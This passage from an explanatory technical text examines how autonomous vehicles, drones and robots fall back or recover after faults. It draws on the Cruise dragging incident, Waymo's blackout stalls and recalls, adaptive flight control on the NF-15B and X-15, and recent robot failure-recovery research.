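The pullover was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent traced it to three errors. The software did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and had the car's own position wrong. The position error came from the map. According to CarExpert, the car was already in the outermost lane but did not register this, so it tried to move over. Exponent found no hardware or software that had stopped working as designed.

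Pulling over suited the side impact that the software had diagnosed, because it clears the lane, but it is about the worst thing to do when a person is under the car. The diagnosis was also open to doubt, because the software had initially braked on the presumption that the obstacle might be a person. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a crash until it has established where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone underneath.

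Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then it was already pulling over. If the car had waited briefly, they would have had a chance to stop it. Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers were under pressure to clear lanes quickly, because earlier Cruise cars had drawn criticism for blocking traffic.

One fallback, the degraded mode, did limit the harm. It had no information about a person, but it responded to the spinning wheel and ended a manoeuvre that could have continued for up to 30 metres.

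Human help then failed too. The remote contractors reported a "minor collision". More than six hours passed before anyone wrote clearly in Cruise's crisis channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise did. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, the DMV did so partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

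Koopman recommends assuming that both source reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Parts of Exponent's report are heavily redacted, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors.

### Waiting for an answer

Two years later, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem. Too many of them stopped at the same time and waited for a person to answer.

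On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote employee for confirmation first. The employee advises the car on the safest action but doesn't drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, requests for confirmation spiked, and the backlog left some cars standing in already congested streets.

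At a hearing in March 2026, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes during the December power outage (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Some accounts report more than 1,500 stalled cars, which is probably a misreading of this figure. *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) puts the company's Bay Area fleet at just over 800, so many cars must have stalled more than once.

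The San Francisco County Transportation Authority lists at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve manually. One stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others obstructed firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. A dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's phone line for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo suspended the service at 6 p.m.

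Outside critics disagree with Waymo more about what the facts imply than about the facts themselves. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, may not have reached a minimal risk condition. He wants the industry's standard definition of that condition to set a minimum. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told reporters that the government should regulate remote operations and require backup staff for catastrophic failures. Koopman called the blackout "a shot across the bow" and said that regulators should demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. Both experts also want further permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Cyprus Mail, which carries both interviews.

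After the Cruise car hit the woman, staying put would have been much safer than moving, but during the blackout, cars that stayed put held up an ambulance. A single rule for stopping can't cover both cases, so the decision to stay or move has to depend on whether the car has just hit something and whom it is blocking.

### How a queue grows

An invented example shows how quickly a help desk can fall behind. A company has 300 cars in a city and ten remote staff, and each request takes one minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help about once every two hours, independently of the others, so the team receives 2.5 requests a minute on average and can answer ten. More than ten would arrive in the same minute only about once in 11 days, so the team looks far larger than necessary.

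Then the power fails, and each of the 300 cars sends one request within ten minutes, an average of 30 a minute. By the end of the ten minutes, the staff have answered 100 cars and 200 are still waiting, the last of which will wait about 20 minutes more. If the requests arrive evenly and the staff answer them in order, the average wait is about ten minutes.

The calculation based on an ordinary day was wrong because it treated the cars as independent. A fleet can also have common-cause failures, because all its cars run the same software and one event can cause the same problem for all of them.

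| Change to the example | Cars waiting after ten minutes | Further wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | 100 | 5 minutes |
| Half as many requests | 50 | 5 minutes |
| Each request takes two minutes | 250 | 50 minutes |

The case in the last row is plausible because stalled cars obstruct each other. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free one car before they could move the next. He also suspects that the industry lacks good systems for ranking and assigning requests when there are too many. Ranking wouldn't shorten the queue, but it could help staff first move a car that is blocking an ambulance.

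Waymo told the hearing that it employed 70 remote staff for its whole fleet, or about one for every 43 cars if all the staff were on duty. A company representative said it could increase the number on duty as demand rose. Since the blackout, Waymo has improved staffing for major incidents and introduced a form of triage. To reduce requests for help, it also now sends its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

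Reducing confirmation requests costs less than hiring more staff, but each confirmation was also a safety check. Dropping that check is reasonable if staff almost always approved the car's plan, but Waymo's account doesn't include how often they did. The update is specific to power cuts. An earthquake could also close roads and bring down the mobile network, and Smith notes that cars without a connection could get no advice. Like the drone, a car needs a default action for when no answer comes, preferably one that moves it out of the way before it waits.

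From July 1, 2026, a California law requires operators to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The fire department can use the line to report a car blocking a road, but someone still has to move the car.

### Detecting water and driving in

Waymo recalled 3,791 cars in May 2026 over a fault in how they responded to standing water after detecting it. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found that on faster roads the software might let a car "slow and then drive into standing water". Slowing is a sensible response to a puddle but not to water that the car can't cross. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) dates the first incident to April 20, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 64 km/h. NHTSA estimated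 that all the recalled cars had the defect, which makes sense for a fault in shared software.

Waymo responded the same day by tightening its weather limits and changing its maps. These changes narrowed the operational design domain but left changes to how the cars respond to floodwater for later. The full remedy was still in development when the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* appeared. After the update, a Waymo car still drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026), and the company suspended service there.

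A heavy storm reached San Francisco on November 18. Waymo had reduced its fleet in advance and stopped service at about 11 a.m., but the mayor said at least five cars had become stuck on flooded streets. One passenger said that a car stopped at a flooded junction and that remote staff needed half an hour to get it into the right-hand lane (Infobae, *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco*, 2026). Press reports do not make clear whether the cars stopped to avoid deeper water or because they had driven into it. If they stopped at the edge, that would be the response that was missing in April, but a car stopped halfway across is a hazard and may be unable to get out.

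The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo withdrew its whole Bay Area fleet at 4 a.m. on November 23, before the next storm. Withdrawn cars can't block a junction, so this is probably the safest fallback a fleet has. It is hardly self-healing, because people make the decision and the service stops entirely. It also requires a forecast, so it can't prevent problems caused by unexpected events such as a substation fire.

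### Cars in construction zones

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones on freeways, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. A monitor can't trigger a fallback for a closure that the system doesn't detect. Waymo had already taken its cars off freeways in May, and it let them return in July.

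Then three Waymo cars entered the same closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard" and stressed that the new incidents came after the company had taken corrective action. Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway driving in its other markets too. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* gives both positions.

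Three cars with the same software made the same mistake, which is unsurprising. It is more worrying that Waymo had found a fault, withdrawn from the roads where it mattered, changed the software and returned with the same fault or a very similar one. Before returning this time, Waymo must show the DMV that its corrections work. This requirement works like the drone's hysteresis, except that a regulator sets the condition.

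### Stopped cars with flat batteries

On July 4, 2026, heavy traffic after San Francisco's fireworks trapped dozens of Waymo cars near the Presidio. Some ran out of charge (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026), and tow trucks had to remove them. Nobody reported injuries. Clearing the cars took several hours, according to Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026).

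Like the hovering drone, an electric car can wait for only a limited time, because its computers and sensors keep drawing power. Once its battery is flat, it can no longer fall back on pulling over or following advice from remote staff. A planner could treat charge as part of the recoverable state and send the car away from a crowd while it still has enough charge to reach a parking space. If a jam is forming, the planner has to make that decision before the road fills up.

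### Fallbacks that nobody reports

The cases above come from news stories and recalls, which rarely include a robotaxi that pulls over, gets an answer in ten seconds and drives on. They show how a fallback can fail, but not how often it does or whether one company's fallbacks are better than another's.

The blackout figures don't show how often the fallback failed. Dividing 1,600 stoppages by 7,000 dark-signal crossings gives 23%, but some cars may have stopped behind other stalled cars, and only some crossings involved a request. The 7,000 crossings don't show that the fallback worked well either, because many of those cars may never have needed it. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of requests and the time each car waited. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that California's utilities commission asked Waymo for the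 number of stalled cars and a timeline in January 2026, and that Waymo's representative declined, citing trade secrets.

Crash statistics don't measure how well fallbacks work. Waymo says that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. Even if that is right, a crash count leaves out a car that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and it would count the Cruise collision as one crash with or without the dragging.

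The evidence is much more detailed for Cruise than for Waymo. Exponent had the Cruise car's own records and could time its errors to within a fraction of a second. For most of the Waymo incidents, the public has only videos, short regulatory summaries and the company's statements, which rarely show whether a stuck car missed the danger, chose a bad response or was waiting for a person. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. A useful public record would include why each fallback began, where the car stopped, how long it stayed there and who moved it.

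## Adapting control after damage

A robotaxi with a fault can usually still steer and brake to a stop, but a drone that loses a rotor has to keep flying until it lands. Its controller must therefore quickly change how it uses the remaining rotors.

### Sharing the work among the remaining actuators

An actuator is a part that moves the machine, such as a motor. Control allocation is the step that turns the forces and turning moments a controller wants into a command for each actuator. Take a vehicle with two thrusters side by side, which receive the commands u₁ and u₂:

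force = u₁ + u₂

turning moment = c(u₁ − u₂)

The constant c depends on how far apart the thrusters are. For a force of 10 without turning, each command is 5. If the second thruster then delivers only half of its command, the same commands produce a force of 7.5 and a turning moment of 2.5c, so the vehicle slows down and veers off course. Software that knows about the damage can solve a corrected pair of equations instead:

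u₁ + 0.5u₂ = 10

u₁ − 0.5u₂ = 0

The answer is u₁ = 5 and u₂ = 10. The vehicle moves as it did before, although the damaged thruster now gets twice the command.

This works only while the commands stay within their limits. If neither command can exceed 8, the damaged thruster delivers at most 4. The healthy one must match it to avoid turning, so the maximum straight-line force falls from 16 to 8, even though the fault removed only a quarter of the total thrust. The vehicle could still produce a force of 10 with u₁ = 6 and u₂ = 8, but it would turn with a moment of 2c. Engineers have to decide in advance whether to sacrifice force or control of turning when the vehicle can't provide both. On a drone, control of tilt usually takes priority because tilt determines the direction of the thrust.

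When a vehicle has more actuators than forces and moments to control, many sets of commands produce the same result. Engineers write the relation as v = Bu, where v lists the wanted forces and moments, u lists the commands, and each column of B gives the effect of one actuator. The pseudo-inverse solution, u = Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹v, has the smallest sum of squared commands. It ignores actuator limits, so designers who need to respect them use an optimiser with constraints. *Fault Tolerant Control of Multirotor UAV for Piloted Outdoor Flights* (2020) describes both options. To account for a worn rotor, the software multiplies that rotor's column of B by the fraction of thrust that remains.

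That fraction has to come from a diagnosis. If the second thruster delivers 40% instead of the estimated 50%, commands of 5 and 10 give a force of 9 and a turning moment of c. Ordinary feedback can correct a small error like this, but not a diagnosis that identifies the wrong thruster as faulty.

### Giving up control of yaw

If one of the two thrusters stops completely, a single command to the other determines both the force and the turning moment. The controller can no longer set them separately, however it calculates that command.

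A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has the same problem when one rotor fails. It normally controls its total thrust, its tilt in two directions and its yaw (rotation about the vertical axis). Rotors opposite each other spin the same way, and the two pairs spin in opposite directions so their twisting effects cancel. If the rear rotor fails, the front rotor must almost stop, or it would flip the drone backwards. The left and right rotors must then each carry half the weight, twice their usual load. Since they spin the same way, nothing cancels their twist, and the body starts to spin.

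The front rotor can still raise the nose by speeding up, but it can't lower the nose, because it can't push downwards. *Fault Tolerant Control of Multirotor UAV for Piloted Outdoor Flights* explains why the drone can still hover. As the body spins, the direction in which it lacks control turns with it, and the uncorrected tilt errors cancel over each turn. The controller stops controlling yaw and tilts the average direction of thrust to hold the drone's position.

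Researchers have developed ways to control quadrotors that have lost several propellers. *Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure* (2020) reviews earlier work, including solutions for quadrotors missing one, two or three propellers and a high-speed flight without one rotor. *Incremental Nonlinear Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadrotor* (2020) presents a controller for the loss of two opposite rotors, tested on a 410-gram quadrotor.

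The delivery drone is better off with six rotors, but the number still working can overstate how much control it has left. In a common layout, neighbouring rotors spin in opposite directions. If the front rotor fails, a balanced hover requires the rear rotor to stop too. The other four can then carry a quarter of the weight each, up from a sixth, so they need at least 50% more thrust than in a normal hover. Because the rear rotor's thrust can't go below zero, the drone can raise its nose only if it also accepts a twist in one particular direction. In calm air it could hold its heading, but in gusts it may have to let the heading drift to keep control of its tilt.

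Spinning also impairs a drone's perception. Its camera images blur, and its rotation may exceed the range its inertial sensor can measure, as happened on Schiaparelli. The obstacle detector may therefore become less reliable just when the drone needs to find a landing site. Descending slowly over ground it has already checked is probably better than finishing the delivery.

### Adjusting a controller from its errors

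Adaptive control changes a controller's parameters while the machine is running, and it works without identifying which part broke. It compares the machine's response with that of a reference model and uses the difference, called the tracking error, to adjust the parameters.

A controller can correct for damage without diagnosing it. Suppose it multiplies every command by a gain k, initially 1, and a damaged actuator delivers half of what it receives. If the desired response is 1, the actual response is 0.5k and the error is e = 1 − 0.5k. After each step, the controller adds γe to k, where γ is the learning rate. With γ = 0.4, the error shrinks by a fifth at each step, from 0.5 to 0.4 to 0.32 and so on, while k approaches 2, the value that fully offsets the damage.

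A high learning rate that suits a damaged machine can destabilise a healthy one. With γ = 3 and the damaged actuator, each error is −0.5 times the last one, so the response overshoots but settles. With a healthy actuator, the same rate makes each error −2 times the last one, so even a small disturbance grows into a large oscillation. Delays make this worse, because the controller keeps correcting an error that its earlier correction has already removed.

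### NASA's F-15 with a jammed tail

Starting in 2006, NASA tested adaptive control on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The aircraft's stabilators, the movable tail surfaces on each side, provide most of its control in pitch and roll. Software simulated damage by holding the left one still. Pulling the stick back then produced half the expected pitching moment and made the aircraft roll. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that fore-and-aft stick movements caused more roll than pitch.

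The control system worked in layers:

1. A reference model converted the pilot's stick movement into the response of an aircraft that handles well.
2. A simplified model of the aircraft calculated which movements of the control surfaces would produce this response.
3. A conventional feedback controller corrected the remaining error.
4. A neural network added a further correction, based on the same error.

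The network was a very simple one. Its output was a sum of input signals, each multiplied by an adjustable weight, and it updated the weights 80 times a second:

dW/dt = −G(ZB + L|Z|W)

Here W stands for the weights, B for the input signals and Z for the error. G sets the speed of learning, and L keeps the weights from growing too large. Engineers also capped the weights and added dead zones, which stopped learning when errors were small. They set the dead zones at 120% of the errors seen in simulated flights of the healthy aircraft.

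Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how hard it was to hold their position precisely on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. Both gave a 2 when there was no fault. The table shows their ratings with the stabilator jammed at three angles, measured from its normal position. Pilot B rated pitch and roll separately when adaptation was on.

| Jam angle | Pilot A, adaptation off | Pilot A, on | Pilot B, off | Pilot B, on (pitch/roll) |
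|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4/7 |
| −2° | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4/7 |
| −4° | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4/4 |

Adaptation gave no consistent benefit. In one flight it reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%, and Pilot A said that the aircraft felt more responsive. But in two of his three tests, Pilot B experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which a pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft and amplify the motion they are meant to stop.

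Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to a weight that fed roll signals into the pitch correction. A second weight could have offset the first. When they raised the second weight from 0.15 to 0.5 in a model of the aircraft, the roll response became normal again. In flight, this weight had stayed low because the roll errors were inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation. A smaller dead zone would let the network respond to such errors but could also make it react to harmless ones.

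The pilots also adapted. Pilot A's rating without the network improved from 5 to 3 between his first and second attempts, and he learned to push the stick diagonally to counter the roll. This left the network less to improve and changed the signals it was learning from.

### A revised controller and an unstable aircraft

*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* describes how Burken, Hanson and colleagues redesigned the network. One input to the original network was the output of the conventional feedback controller. This output and the learning signal came from the same error and usually had the same sign, so the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction even when errors were tiny. A delay of four or five computer cycles, about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, added persistent errors that increased the weight further.

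They removed this input, made the weights decay over time and used one dead zone for each axis. They also slowed the learning during aggressive manoeuvres, when large errors are normal and are weak evidence of damage. In rolling manoeuvres with the stabilator jammed, the largest error in roll rate was about 14 degrees a second without adaptation, no better with the first network, and 7 degrees a second with the revised one.

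The average pilot rating for precise formation flying was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the first network and 3 with the revised one. These averages come from very few flights. The 5 appears to be the mean of Pilot A's 3 and Pilot B's 7, and Burken and colleagues say that a definitive rating would need more data. The drop in roll error is stronger evidence than the ratings.

Adaptation helped more clearly with another kind of damage. The test aircraft had small wings, called canards, in front of its main wings. Engineers could make the aircraft progressively less stable by changing how the canards moved. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports measurements of the phase margin, which is how many degrees of a 360-degree cycle the feedback can lag before oscillations start to grow. The canard setting is 1 for the normal aircraft, and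 more negative values mean less stability.

| Canard setting | Phase margin without adaptation | Phase margin with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.0 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.5 | 17.4° | 46.3° |

The benefit grew with the damage. Measured in time, the gain is smaller than it looks because the adapted controller also reacted faster. At a setting of −1.5, the figures imply that the aircraft could tolerate about 0.21 seconds of extra delay with adaptation and 0.15 without.

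However, the network's weights kept changing when a pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at −1.5. One weight hit its limit, and the controller became more aggressive. Bosworth warns that this could eventually shake the aircraft's structure. The network had no measurement of its own stability margin, so it could respond to a shrinking margin only after oscillations had begun.

A mathematical proof showed that the F-15 system's errors and weights would stay bounded. Such proofs use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that the adaptation law keeps from growing without limit. The first network's roll problem doesn't contradict the proof, because a bounded oscillation can still make an aircraft very unpleasant to fly.

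### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, explains that the MH-96 was designed to keep its gain as high as possible. It lowered the gain when oscillations in its output, at around half a cycle a second, exceeded a threshold, and raised it otherwise. This suited an aircraft that left the atmosphere and re-entered it, because control surfaces have little effect in thin air and a large effect in dense air. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as good as the other two or better.

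On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15 to about 80 kilometres. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc, and the arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported that warning lights for his computer and instruments were on. The aircraft drifted sideways while ground controllers told him he was "looking real good". At 10:34:01 he reported a spin.

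Adams came out of the spin after 29 seconds, upside down and diving. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. It drove the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at their maximum speed of 26 degrees a second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

The adaptive controller was only one of the causes. Nobody had required the experiment to pass environmental tests, because it wasn't considered critical to the flight. The main attitude instrument had two display modes, and Adams seems to have mistaken one for the other. But the MH-96 was known before the flight to tend to oscillate near maximum gain, and Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from those oscillations. They think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations if he had switched the system off when he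 changed to manual control, as the procedure required. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the accident the only loss of crew in an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident by reducing one control surface's effectiveness by 80%. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, dived while spinning and showed a similar limit cycle. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, and the simulated aircraft completed the flight.

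One improvement is in how the controller handles actuators at their limits. If a control surface can't move any further, the aircraft will miss its target whatever the controller's parameters. An older adaptive system might keep raising its gain in response, while the modern one calculates how much of the error comes from the limit and learns only from the rest. The two-thruster vehicle would have the same problem, since its controller could raise its gain indefinitely without getting more than 4 out of the damaged thruster.

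Dydek and colleagues also claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with their controller, which a simulation can't establish. They simulated a lasting loss of control, whereas the real electrical disturbance came and went and also affected the instruments. They also didn't simulate a pilot misreading a display. Their results do support the narrower conclusion that a modern adaptive controller can handle a large loss of control that the MH-96 could not. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive control system for the agency's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

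### Searching through stored behaviours

A walking robot that has lost a leg may need a completely different gait, and adjusting a few weights won't produce one. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) presents Intelligent Trial and Error, a method that let a damaged robot find a new behaviour in less than two minutes without diagnosing the damage.

Before the robot goes into service, a computer builds a map of thousands of behaviours and predicts how well each one performs. The map has to be varied as well as good. For a six-legged robot, it should include gaits that hardly use the left front leg, even though an intact robot would never choose them. After the damage, the robot searches the map:

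1. It tries the gait with the best prediction and measures the result.
2. A statistical model called a Gaussian process updates the predictions for the other gaits, changing similar ones most.
3. A procedure called Bayesian optimisation picks the next gait to try, weighing a good prediction against what the trial might reveal.
4. The robot stops when a gait it has tried does nearly as well as the best remaining prediction.

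Suppose the model predicts a speed of 0.30 metres a second for gait A, 0.29 for gait B, which is very similar to A, and 0.25 for gait C, which is very different. The robot tries A and reaches only 0.05, a shortfall of 0.25. If the model gives A and B a correlation of 0.9, B's prediction falls by 0.9 × 0.25, to about 0.07. If the correlation between A and C is 0.1, C's prediction falls only to about 0.23, so the robot tries C next. The search needs few trials because each failure lowers the predictions for all similar gaits.

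The search can't create new behaviours, so it can succeed only if one already in the map still works on the damaged robot. The robot must also be able to fail trials safely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a successor to this method that needs no reset to the starting point between trials. This helps a robot in a collapsed building, but it is little use to the drone, which could fall almost five metres during one second of a bad trial.

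### Inferring the present conditions

Training can prepare a controller for many conditions, so that in operation it only has to identify the current one. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) does this for a four-legged robot. The method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, has two learned parts. The base policy chooses leg movements based on the robot's state and a short summary of conditions such as friction and load. A simulator can supply this summary during training, but a real robot can't measure the conditions directly. The second part, the adaptation module, therefore learns to estimate the summary from recent movements and commands. If the legs keep moving less than commanded, for instance, the robot may be carrying a heavy load.

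Kumar and colleagues trained both parts entirely in simulation, then ran them on a real A1 robot without further tuning. The robot walked on sand, pebbles, stairs and slippery or soft ground. They list wear and tear among the changes a robot must handle, but walking on varied terrain is weaker evidence that the method can handle broken parts. A weak motor resembles a heavy load in some ways, but a missing leg does not, and if the simulation never included one, the module has no suitable summary to infer.

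The base policy doesn't change in operation, so it avoids the F-15's drifting weights, but it also can't learn a response that training left out.

*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) combines training in advance with adaptive control. Its main assumption is that the forces on a drone in different winds are mixtures of the same basic patterns:

force ≈ φ(x)a

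Here x is the drone's state, φ(x) is a set of patterns that a neural network learned from just 12 minutes of flight data, and a is a short list of coefficients that depend on the wind. During flight, the controller updates only the coefficients, which is much faster than retraining the network.

In a wind tunnel with winds of up to 12.1 metres a second, a drone using Neural-Fly followed its path with substantially smaller errors than it did with the best conventional adaptive controllers of the time. Neural-Fly is also proven to be exponentially stable, meaning that errors shrink by at least a fixed proportion each second until they reach a level set by the remaining disturbances. The tests varied the wind but did not damage the drone. A broken propeller might produce forces that no mixture of the learned patterns can match, and the errors would then settle at a higher level, perhaps too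 high to fly safely.

### Choosing between the methods

These experiments are old enough that they are better evidence of how each method behaves than of what the best controllers can now do.

| Method | Time to adapt | Preparation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reallocation | One control step after the diagnosis | Model of every actuator | Exact if the diagnosis is right and no command hits its limit |
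| F-15 adaptive control | Seconds to about a minute | Simplified aircraft model and tuned learning rates | Errors and weights stay bounded |
| Intelligent Trial and Error | Under two minutes | Thousands of behaviours | No assurance that a stored behaviour will work |
| RMA | While walking | Training in varied simulations | No assurance outside the simulated conditions |
| Neural-Fly | While flying | 12 minutes of flight data | Errors shrink exponentially to a limited level |

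If one of the drone's rotors stops suddenly, reallocation is the natural choice, because motor sensors can identify the fault almost immediately and the drone can't wait for a search. The time in the table doesn't include the delay from a slower diagnosis, such as the 2.4 seconds that the underwater vehicle took to respond to its damaged thrusters. Adaptive control is better suited to a bent propeller or a shifted parcel, which no list of faults describes exactly. It can also correct errors left by a rough diagnosis.

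None of the methods can produce thrust that the remaining rotors lack, so the planner needs the damage estimate as well as the controller.

Like robust control, adaptation can hide damage, but the controller's changing parameters can reveal it. In Bosworth's flights, one of the network's weights changed consistently in proportion to the simulated damage. A monitor on the drone could track such a weight and trigger an inspection when it changes too much.

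## Recovering a failed task and updating the model

A robot can fail at a task even when all its parts work. Suppose a robot arm knocks over the cup it was about to fill. Its policy was trained on recordings in which the cup stood upright, so it may go on trying to pour. One repair is to set the cup upright, which returns the robot to a situation the existing policy can handle but fixes only this failure. Another is to change the policy, for instance by training it on tipped cups. This may also help with the next tipped cup, but it may make the policy worse at something it used to do well.

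Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, distinguish recovering a failed task from updating the model by whether the correction survives a reset. A correction that disappears when the next task begins is local to the task, so by this standard a robot that skilfully rights the same cup every morning has not improved. To show a lasting gain, the robot has to do better in later, independent attempts.

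### Recovery skills and human help

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recova*, use both repairs on real two-armed robots. One policy does the task and another does the recovering. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, acts as the monitor:

1. Every 20 seconds, it checks whether the task is complete.
2. Every 10 seconds, it compares recent images with the starting scene and decides whether the robot needs help.
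3. If something is out of place and the recovery policy has learned a suitable skill, such as "push the stuck ring down", that policy takes over for up to 50 seconds. If the scene is intact but the robot has stalled, a person finishes the task.
4. After a recovery, the monitor checks whether the scene is fit for another attempt. If it isn't, a person performs the recovery.

After two interventions in a row, a person demonstrates the whole task, which prevents an endless cycle of failure and recovery.

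The monitor typically takes 4.5 seconds to decide whether to intervene. A ring that gets stuck just after a check can therefore wait about 14.5 seconds for help. This does no harm to a ring on a peg, but the delivery drone would fly almost 220 metres in that time. (The failure predictors that read a policy's activations respond in milliseconds and might trigger such a check sooner.)

Liu and colleagues ran 20 trials of each task with three versions of the system. The second had learned from its own successful runs and from human demonstrations, and the third could also use the recovery skills.

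| Successful trials | Pencil box | Stack rings | Draw tile | Discard tile | Total of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 19 |
| After retraining | 14 | 15 | 17 | 16 | 62 |
| With recovery skills as well | 17 | 18 | 18 | 17 | 70 |

Retraining added 43 successes, and the recovery skills added eight. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least eight about one time in ten, but the improvement on all four tasks is encouraging.

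The robots also needed less human help, but Liu and colleagues tracked this over successive rounds for only one task, drawing a mahjong tile. People took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. With only seven episodes, the true takeover rate in the fourth round could still be as high as about 35%. In a later session with four robots, people were still in control 11% of the time.

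In simulation, written programs carried out the recovery, and average success was 78.8% on one benchmark and 64.9% on another. Published results for versions of the same type of policy without recovery programs were 33.5% and 36.0%. Part of the gain may come from programs that finished the task themselves, since those runs also counted as successes.

### Recovery programs that teach the policy

Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCoEvo*, use recovery programs mainly to produce training data. The updated policy then works without them. Each round has four steps:

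1. The policy attempts each task 50 or 200 times in simulation, and GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, studies a sample of the failures.
2. The model groups failures that stop at the same step in the same way, such as a robot standing at a closed drawer with both hands full.
3. For each group, it writes one detector, which finds the failure in recordings, and one recovery program. It accepts the program only if the program completes the failed step from at least 70% of the failure states set aside for testing.
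4. The program runs from the recorded failures and from altered copies of them. The successful recoveries become training data.

After two rounds, success rose from 79% to 93% on the RoboTwin benchmark and from 79% to 91% on ten RoboCasa tasks. On six longer household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, success rose from 23% to 34%, and the share of goal conditions met rose from 0.40 to 0.56. On RoboTwin, the policy also recovered by itself from 54% of the targeted failures after one round, up from 18%.

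Changing the policy also changed how it failed, so the old detectors no longer matched its failures. The table shows how many failed runs those detectors attributed to the correct failure type.

| Detectors and policy | BEHAVIOR-1K | RoboTwin | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detectors, original policy | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| First detectors, updated policy | 54% | 60% | 72% |
| Revised detectors, updated policy | 96% | 93% | 94% |

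A successful repair can thus cause a distribution shift for the monitor, which is another reason to retest the drone's monitor after every detector update.

All of these results come from simulation, where the detectors can read the position of every object directly. A real robot would have to estimate those positions from its cameras, with some error.

### A recovery that never started

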